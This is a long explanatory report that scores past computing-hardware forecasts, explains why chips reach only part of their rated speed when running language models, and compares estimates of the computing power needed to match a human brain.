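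Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million machine could run a detailed copy of a human brain in real time. They gave two dates for each level of detail, one from the trend for supercomputers and one from the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the machine simulates | FLOP/s needed | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
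| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical activity as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The supercomputer dates seem to contain a mistake. The table lists a $1 million machine as reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cites Roadrunner, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million according to another part of the report. The formula in the report's appendix gives only 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1 million in that year. Correcting the price by a factor of 100 delays the three dates by 7.4 years, to about 2026, 2041 and 2052.

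Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for ordinary computers started from 2.3 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, but they noted in a footnote that some people already put consumer GPUs at about 5 billion. They added that an emulation able to run on such hardware could gain several orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about which machine to count was therefore far larger than any error in the growth rate over the next few years.

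Whether the forecast for 2019 was accurate depends on the numerical precision used. At 64 bits, the precision of the TOP500 data, no machine at any price could do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before 2022. In 2020, $1 million in 2007 dollars would have bought nearly 1,800 RTX 3080s, with a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 32 bits and 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 4 bits. The forecast was therefore 19 times too high at 32 bits and almost right at 4 bits.

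However, the cards would have had too little memory to emulate a brain. They would have held about 18 terabytes, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the simplest of these three emulations needs 8,000. Four-bit numbers may also be too imprecise, since that memory estimate allows eight bits for each changing quantity in the model.

### The scores

The table lists the hardware forecasts. Where two values appear for one machine, the first is for 32-bit arithmetic and the second for 4-bit. A score below 1 means the forecast was too low.

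| Forecaster | Quantity | Prediction | Actual value | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components per chip | 65,000 in 1975 | about 33,000 | 2 |
| Moore, 1975 | components per chip | several million in 1985 | 2 million in memory, 275,000 in a processor | about 2 and 10 |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | clock speed | 29 GHz in 2016 | about 4 GHz | 7 |
| Intel, 2001 | clock speed | 20 GHz in 2007 | under 4 GHz | over 5 |
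| TOP500 trend, 2008 | fastest machine, 64 bits | 6.2 exaFLOPS in 2022 | 1.1 exaFLOPS | 6 |
| Moravec, 1988 | operations/s for $10 million | 10¹³ before 2010 | over 10¹³ for $6 million in 2004 | under 1 |
| Moravec, 1988 | operations/s for $1,000 | 10¹³ by 2030 | 4 × 10¹³ in 2020, at 32 bits | 0.2 |
| Moravec, 1998 | instructions/s for $1,000 | 10¹⁴ before 2030 | 10¹⁴ or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ in 2025 | 1 or 0.06 |
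| Kurzweil, 1999 | calculations/s for $4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2019 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ or 4 × 10¹⁵ | 80 or 5 |
| Kurzweil, later timeline | calculations/s for $1,000 | 10¹⁶ in 2020 | 4 × 10¹³ or 7 × 10¹⁴ | 230 or 15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOP/s for $1 million | 10¹⁸ in 2019 | 5 × 10¹⁶ or 8.5 × 10¹⁷ | 19 or 1.2 |

### What the machines were expected to do

Most of these forecasters cared about hardware because of its uses, and their claims about what machines would do should be judged separately. In 1965 Moore made the modest prediction that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. All three exist, but he gave no dates, so this prediction cannot be called accurate in the same sense as his forecast of 65,000 components.

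Moravec argued that AI had progressed slowly because researchers only had computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that machine abilities would now rise with computing power. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted person-sized robots by 2010 with the mental abilities of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010 people could buy small robots that vacuumed, but none that did all these chores, even though computer hardware was progressing as he had forecast.

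Hans Moravec expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040, so it is too early to judge that forecast. His 1998 paper compared human skills to a landscape that computers gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This order has held fairly well for physical skills, since few homes had a general-purpose robot when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. But fluent conversation came sooner than the order suggests.

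Future and Cosmos quotes, with page numbers, many of Kurzweil's predictions about daily life in 2019. He predicted that software teachers would conduct most learning, most transactions would involve a simulated person, and most roads would have automated driving systems. None of this was true in 2019. He also wrote that people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities". Future and Cosmos counts this as wrong, but a few people did use companion chatbots in 2019, and "beginning" is too vague to settle whether he was right.

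Some of these abilities came a few years later. AI tutors and companions became common after 2022, and phones that translate a call in an imitation of the speaker's own voice went on sale in about 2025. Kurzweil had expected a perfected translating telephone by 2009. Companies could offer these services without a $4,000 computer that had the speed he attributed to the brain, because they ran most of them in data centres and shared the hardware among many users. His forecast that computers would simulate a whole human brain by 2025 has failed, and his date of 2030 for machines that match human intelligence in range and subtlety has not yet arrived.

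Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful, giving the earliest dates at which the hardware could be affordable. An emulation would also require a detailed scan of a brain and a good model of its cells. They expected that, if a model of electrical activity is enough, human emulations would arrive before mid-century and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

Their figures allow one test of how much the hardware achieves by itself. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human, so by their scaling, the simplest of the three emulations would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse. Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, but eighteen years later no one has produced a working copy of a mouse's brain. The missing scans and cell models can explain this, so the computing estimate may still be right, but the required hardware can evidently exist for many years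 before anyone gets the expected result from it.

### Studies of forecast accuracy

A dozen famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the striking successes and failures. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for studies that had scored large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and concluded that he could learn little from them.

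The best-known of these studies, by Richard Albright in 2002, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of all the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady improvements in the capability and cost of the underlying technology. The result suggests that computing is easier to forecast than most fields, though the 80% figure covers only a small part of one list.

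Muehlhauser also commissioned a retrospective from the researcher Carie Mullins, who had helped with an earlier study of this kind. Mullins registered the method in advance and extracted forecasts from old documents. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from and was not convinced by the model of random guessing that the study used for comparison. Without a credible comparison, a hit rate is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can raise it just by choosing easy questions.

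Some forecasts in Mullins's collection are precise enough to check against the actual figures. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide concentration in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Both quantities change slowly, and extending a straight line would also have predicted them well.

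Other forecasts are too vague to check. According to one from 1964, automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that could only beat people at chess. Any forecast that a machine will match a person has the same problem unless the forecaster names the tasks and says who will judge the work.

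A precise forecast may become impossible to check if people stop measuring the quantity it predicted. For example, Moravec used MIPS, a standard unit in the 1990s, but graphics cards have no official MIPS rating, and converting their speed can change the answer by a factor of three or more. Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities. Without them, we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had given each prediction a 50% chance, which would be a good result, or a 90% chance, which would be a bad one.

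Better evidence will take time to collect. For his *Expert Political Judgment* project, Philip Tetlock asked experts precise questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the main results in 2005. Accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. The questions were mostly about politics and economics, so the results may not apply to computing.

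### Trends and mechanisms

People often conclude from this history that broad trends are more reliable than forecasts of a particular mechanism. Several cases support this. In 1975 Moore thought electron beams or X-rays would provide the finer patterns future chips needed, but manufacturers kept printing chips for decades with light of ever shorter wavelengths. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over chips around 2008. They never did, but parallel processors made of ordinary transistors reached the speed he had predicted. Intel's 2001 statement was accurate about the number of transistors, but its clock speed was five times too high.

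Moore's 1975 forecast improved on his earlier trend because he examined the mechanisms behind it. The broad TOP500 trend had been remarkably regular for 15 years, but forecasts that extended it have since been badly wrong, and the people who studied heat were right about the cause. Engineers seem to be better at identifying which source of progress will run out than at predicting what will replace it. A forecast built from components, such as Epoch AI's 2022 model of GPU speed, may therefore be right about those components and still be too low for computing as a whole.

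Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts differ mostly because they assumed different growth rates. Moravec gives about 500 MIPS for the computers that robotics researchers used in 1998. From there, Kurzweil's 2019 target required a tenfold gain about every 2.8 years. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a line to the data in Kurzweil's own book and found a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, so he was relying on progress to accelerate sharply. Moravec's target required a tenfold gain only every six years. Moravec had also seen progress speed up, from a doubling every two years after the war to one every 12 months in the late 1990s. If he had extended the latest rate, he would have predicted brain-scale home computers for about 2016.

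## How much of a chip's rated speed becomes useful work?

Most of the scores above compare a forecast with peak speed, but the share of the peak that a program reaches varies widely. LineShine sustains about 80% on the TOP500 test, a well-tuned training run for a large language model reaches about half, and a GPU that generates text for one user can reach less than 1%. Doubling a chip's peak speed doubles its useful work only if arithmetic is the bottleneck, and memory is often the limit instead.

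### The roofline model

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, gives the highest speed a program can reach when either step can hold it up:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units per second. Operations per byte is the number of FLOP the program performs for each byte it fetches. On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it levels off at the chip's peak speed, forming a line shaped like a roof.

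*AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests and analyses chips, gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. The ratio is 591 FLOP per byte. A program that does fewer than 591 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory leaves some arithmetic units idle, and it would run no faster on a chip with a higher peak but the same memory bandwidth.

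Language models do both kinds of work. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI hardware platforms, distinguishes "prefill", in which the model reads the user's text, from "decode", in which it writes the answer. In prefill, the model processes many tokens at once (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). The chip uses each number it fetches in many operations, so its peak speed limits the pace. Decode produces one token at a time because each depends on the one before, and memory bandwidth limits the pace.

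### One user or three hundred

Consider a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), each one byte long. They take up 70 gigabytes, which just fits into the H100's 80. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight:

70 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second = 0.021 seconds, or 48 tokens per second

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion FLOP. The arithmetic units alone would allow far more:

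1,979 trillion ÷ 140 billion = about 14,100 tokens per second

The chip does only two operations per byte and uses 0.3% of its peak speed. An operator can close the gap to peak speed by serving many users together, because the chip then reads each weight once and uses it for everybody's next token. The table shows the ideal case, in which the chip reads only the weights.

| Users at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Share of peak speed |
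|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 480 | 48 | 3% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 48 | 34% |
| 295 | 14,100 | 48 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 14,100 | 14 | 100% |

Up to 295 users could share this chip without slowing one another down, but in real systems, serving more people at once raises total output and lowers output per user well before that point. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes a nightly test that records both measures.

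Some customers pay for speed instead. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* mentions buyers who need a token every seven milliseconds, three times the pace of the H100 in this example. Three H100s that each held a third of the weights could just reach that pace, if sending data between them took no time. With one user, more than 99% of their arithmetic capacity would still go unused.

Memory size also limits how many people can share a chip. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results in a "key-value cache" to avoid recomputing them. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 can hold 61,000 tokens, or 30 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The chip must read the caches as well as the weights at each step, so it would generate about 1,260 tokens per second across all 30 conversations,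 9% of what its arithmetic units allow.

### The same arithmetic with more memory

Comparing NVIDIA's H200 with the H100 isolates the effect of memory, because the two chips have the same arithmetic units and peak speed, but the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes) and higher bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second). Tracking FLOP/s per device would show no progress between the two.

The H200's extra bandwidth makes it 43% faster than the H100 for a single user, but its extra memory matters more when there are many users. After loading the weights, the H200 has room for 216 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and the same calculation gives about 7,400 tokens per second, nearly six times the H100's output.

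Reported gains are smaller than that. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on Llama 2 70B and 1.6 times as fast on the larger GPT-3. Wing VC also puts the gain from bandwidth at 1.9-fold for chips of equal rated speed. The calculation leaves out prefill, which is no faster on the H200, and operators can spread a model over several H100s to free memory for more conversations. Even so, a 90% gain with no change in rated speed is larger than many forecasters' errors over several years.

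SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a similar result for two newer chips. The GB300 costs 1.2 times as much per hour as the GB200, and its specifications implied at most 1.5 times the performance, or 1.25 times the performance per dollar. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, measured performance per dollar reached 2.31 times the GB200's. The GB300 has 278 gigabytes of memory per chip, compared with 186 for the GB200, and SemiAnalysis explains that this lets operators divide up the model in ways that do not fit on the older hardware.

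A chip with a lower rating can even be faster. Groq's processor has roughly a tenth of the H100's peak speed but keeps its data in very fast memory on the chip. Golden and colleagues found that it ran some individual operations up to 300 times as fast as the H100. However, this kind of memory is small. Depending on the platform, a model like Llama 3.1 70B needs 2 to 576 processors, which must exchange data. In their analysis, Groq was among the best options for decode only when they assumed that this exchange took no time.

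### Utilisation in practice

Like prefill, training processes many tokens at once, so it makes better use of the arithmetic units. Utilisation in training usually means the FLOP the model's mathematics requires, divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time.

SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked how much of their rated speed H100s used when training a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters. During 2024, better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit arithmetic. At the end of the year, each chip did about 530 trillion useful FLOP/s at 16 bits and 780 trillion at 8 bits. Switching to 8 bits doubled the rated speed but raised the useful speed by only 46%.

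Newer chips can start further below their rated speed because their software is immature. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis reported that nobody was yet running the largest training jobs on the GB200, partly because the machines failed too often. The software has since improved. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, which covers the November 2026 round of an industry benchmark, reports that software tuning raised training speed on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20 to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model.

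Raising utilisation from 54% to 100% would make a training run only 1.85 times as fast on the same chips. That is a large gain over one or two years but adds almost nothing to a forecast to 2100.

Published tests of inference (running a trained model) usually report tokens per second rather than the share of peak speed achieved. Power use offers some indirect evidence of that share. Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPUs drew 45 to 60% of their rated power during decode, as one would expect if many arithmetic units were waiting for data. But AMD's MI300 and the processors from Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75 to 100% in the same phase, so power is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic a chip is doing.

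### Amdahl's law

Faster arithmetic speeds up only the part of a job that consists of arithmetic. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI agent that writes software takes ten seconds per step, nine generating text on a GPU and one waiting for an ordinary processor to run a tool, such as a test of the code. The one-second wait is realistic. According to NVIDIA, AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark for coding agents, uses it as the median delay. A GPU ten times as fast would cut the step to 1.9 seconds, making the agent 5.3 times as fast. An infinitely fast GPU would make the agent only ten times as fast, because the one-second wait would remain.

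The law limits how soon one agent finishes its task, but the GPU can serve another agent while the first one waits, so the number of agents is not limited in the same way.

Amdahl's law would explain the 46% gain in training speed from doubling the speed of arithmetic if arithmetic took up 63% of the running time. The other 37% would be work that 8-bit arithmetic does not speed up, such as communication between chips. This estimate is rough, since the 8-bit software may have been less well tuned.

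### The growth of memory bandwidth

In its 2023 study of AI chips, Epoch AI found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled about every four years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. After ten years at those rates, a chip has 20 times the peak speed but only 5.4 times the bandwidth.

If both trends lasted for 75 years, bandwidth would grow by a factor of only 3 × 10⁵, and programs would need to do 20,000 times as many operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units equally busy. A model that generates text for one user must read all its weights for each token, so it would speed up only as much as bandwidth did.

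The gap has not widened at that rate since. NVIDIA's 2024 B200 has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's. Its rating of 9,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits suggests about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, 2.3 times the H100's. The B200 therefore needs about 560 operations per byte to reach its peak, slightly fewer than the H100.

Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory as the most expensive component of an AI chip, and perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. FLOP/s per dollar includes the cost of that memory in the chip's price but does not measure what the memory adds to performance.

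### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index measures the capacity to run AI agents by estimating how many of their requests a chip can serve at once. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November. Each modeled request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

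Such long contexts make memory size very important. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for 262,000 tokens would fill 43 gigabytes, so an H100 holding the 8-bit weights could not fit even one such request. SemiAnalysis explains that operators move part of the cache to slower memory or disks, and that the software must do this efficiently to maintain speed.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with the sales of all AI chips to date. Li estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak speed at 8 bits grew 2.6-fold. Using peak speed as a proxy would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of 1.8.

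Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. These chips provided 73% of the modelled capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak speed. The index counts one GB300 as eight H200s, though its 8-bit rating is about 2.5 times that of an H200.

Real performance can be much lower than the index's modelled figures. When Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the modelled throughput. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. Even if Blackwell chips delivered half their modelled capacity and all other chips delivered their full capacity, capacity would still have grown at least 2.9-fold, slightly more than peak speed did.

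NVIDIA reports a much bigger gain on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, with a system of GB300s running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. That is the seller's best case, for one model at one required response speed. The benchmark's requests were also shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens, so the two results come from different workloads.

Epoch AI expects capacity to grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. By the index, NVIDIA's Rubin has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, but its 8-bit rating is about 3.5 times as high. Peak 8-bit speed therefore overstates the step from the GB300 to Rubin by about 60%. It understated the step from the H200 to the GB300 by a factor of about three.

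## How many operations per second would match a person?

Converting useful computing speed into human-level output requires an estimate of how many operations per second match one person. Some forecasters estimate how much computation the brain's cells do and count a machine of that speed as one person. Others work out how many operations a trained language model needs to write a token, and compare its pace with a person's. The two methods give very different answers. A widely used figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a mid-sized language model can produce text as fast as a person talks using less than a thousandth of that.

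### Counting spikes

The fullest study of the brain's computation is Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), which Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used in her own forecast. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gives most weight to the one that adds up the work of the brain's cells.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses with other neurons, and at each one makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out much of the biology. His arithmetic has four steps.

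1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.
3. Modelling one arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP. A single addition is enough if all that matters is how far the spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage, and the factor of 100 allows for complications.
4. Multiplying gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

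Working out whether each neuron fires adds 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, to add little, since most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes.

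The estimate depends heavily on how often neurons fire, and the brain's energy use helps narrow the range of plausible rates. A 2003 study by Peter Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At 1.8 per second, the cells would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of 10 to 100 per second. Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶, the figure on which he based his failed hardware forecast for 2019. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.

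The arithmetic can also be low-precision. Most of the studies Carlsmith cites estimate that a synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and 5 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. The 8-bit ratings of AI chips are therefore the fairest to compare with his range.

The weak point is the number of FLOP per spike. Nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs and outputs in a living brain, so nobody can check whether one addition captures what the neuron does with a spike. Better recordings might not settle the question. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s that they could observe and manipulate completely. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

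### Programs, energy and communication

Another method takes the computing speed a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations per second, then multiplied by about 100,000 to get his figure of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than he assumed, including anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light.

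Carlsmith redoes this calculation in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of his study. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though he is very unsure of this. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use or the number of cells. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

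Carlsmith gets lower numbers from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then supposes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes both assumptions as "very made-up", and other plausible values give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with systems for vision, speech and translation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

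The brain's energy use gives an approximate upper limit on the computing needed to match a person. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature the Landauer limit allows that much power to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ideal computer using the same power could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased 8 bits, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the multiplier circuits of present chips. This isn't a strict limit on the computing a machine needs, because the brain may not work in steps that resemble FLOP, and a program that imitates it could need many operations for each bit the brain erases. Several of Carlsmith's experts were nevertheless confident that the requirement is far below the limit.

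The last method estimates the brain's computing speed from how much communication it does. AI Impacts (2015) treated each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which a supercomputer benchmark measures as traversed edges per second. The brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ of these steps per second, and the supercomputers that AI Impacts examined performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each one. If brains have the same ratio, they do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratio is the same, and there is little reason to expect it, since engineers choose a computer's balance between arithmetic and communication to suit its customers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication capacity with that of NVIDIA's V100 chip and found the brain's comparable or inferior, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s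 or less.

### What "enough" means

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. In both cases he assumes the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create", and as much memory and bandwidth as the program needs.

Carlsmith claims only that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match a person, not that the brain runs at that speed. A more efficient program might need far fewer, and the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic at all. He illustrates both points with a bridge. Counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use far fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer.

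His probabilities are personal judgements. His training is in philosophy, he did not choose his experts as a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low requirements. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) nevertheless adopts the figure of 10¹⁵ as its benchmark for one human mind. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and explains that "brain-equivalents" are a unit of reference, not a claim that a computer of that speed reproduces a mind.

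### Why other estimates are higher

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for their three main levels of detail. These figures are higher than Carlsmith's because an emulation has to reproduce how a brain works internally, while Carlsmith's program only has to do the same tasks as well as a brain does.

Sandberg and Bostrom also count updates differently from Carlsmith. Their simplest emulation with individual neurons has 10¹⁵ connections and updates each one 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts only spikes, at most one per second at each synapse, which reduces the number of updates at least a thousandfold. He also points out that, at 10 FLOP per update, Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the 10¹⁸ they printed. Their emulation of electrical activity inside each neuron has 10¹⁵ compartments (short sections of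 a cell), each needing 1,000 FLOP per step and 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. Tracking 100 chemicals in each of ten times as many compartments raises the total to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

The choice of firing rate explains another high estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 per second, which is the fastest a neuron could conceivably fire. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same formula gives 9 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

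| Estimate | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, cells | spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec | retina, edges and motion only | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, retina | networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| AI Impacts | communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | neurons at their top firing rate | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁸ |
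| Sandberg and Bostrom | emulation at three levels of detail | 10¹⁸, 10²², 10²⁵ |

The overlap of these estimates between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations per second is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods share inputs, such as the number of synapses. The retina and visual cortex figures also depend on scaling factors that nobody has measured well.

### Evidence since 2020

The biggest challenge to Carlsmith's range came from studies of single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. In the version published in 2021, the network needed five to eight layers to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith, who saw a draft, noted that using such a network for every neuron could raise the estimate for the whole brain to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

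In 2023, however, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell model with a smaller network of fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters. If each parameter takes two operations per millisecond, 10¹¹ neurons would need at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 1/500 of 10²¹ but still above the top of Carlsmith's range. Both teams imitated a simulated cell, and neither result shows how much of the cell's behaviour matters for any task.

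Energy measurements, by contrast, suggest a lower figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites a 2021 finding by William Levy and Victoria Calvert that the brain spends about 95% of its neural energy on communication. If only 5% goes to computation, the Landauer ceiling on computation falls twentyfold.

Researchers have also run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The team gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain, and guessed the wiring from a coarse scan. The simulation doesn't show how much computing a person's abilities need, because the network has none of those abilities.

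Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron needs 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. A whole human brain would then need about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and up to 8.6 petabytes of memory. Running at their 8-bit peak, 435 H100s could supply the higher speed, but holding 8.6 petabytes would take more than 100,000 of them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power.

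### From tokens to workers

The other exchange rate avoids the brain. At two FLOP per parameter, a language model that uses 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 30% utilisation then writes

0.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,500 tokens per second

A person who talks at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so the chip, at 1,500 tokens a second, is 450 times as fast. It is about 1,700 times as fast as someone who types 40 words a minute. The chip's speed is a total across many conversations, since memory bandwidth would keep any one of them much slower. Models that reason before they answer also write a lot of text that nobody reads. If a model writes eight reasoning tokens for each token in its answer, the chip delivers 167 answer tokens a second, which is still 50 times the pace of speech.

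This rate measures only speed, not the quality of the text. A model with a thousandth of the parameters would write 1.5 million tokens a second on the same chip at the same utilisation. It would count as a thousand times as many people, even though its text would be much worse. We can convert tokens per second into a number of workers only after someone has shown that the model does their work.

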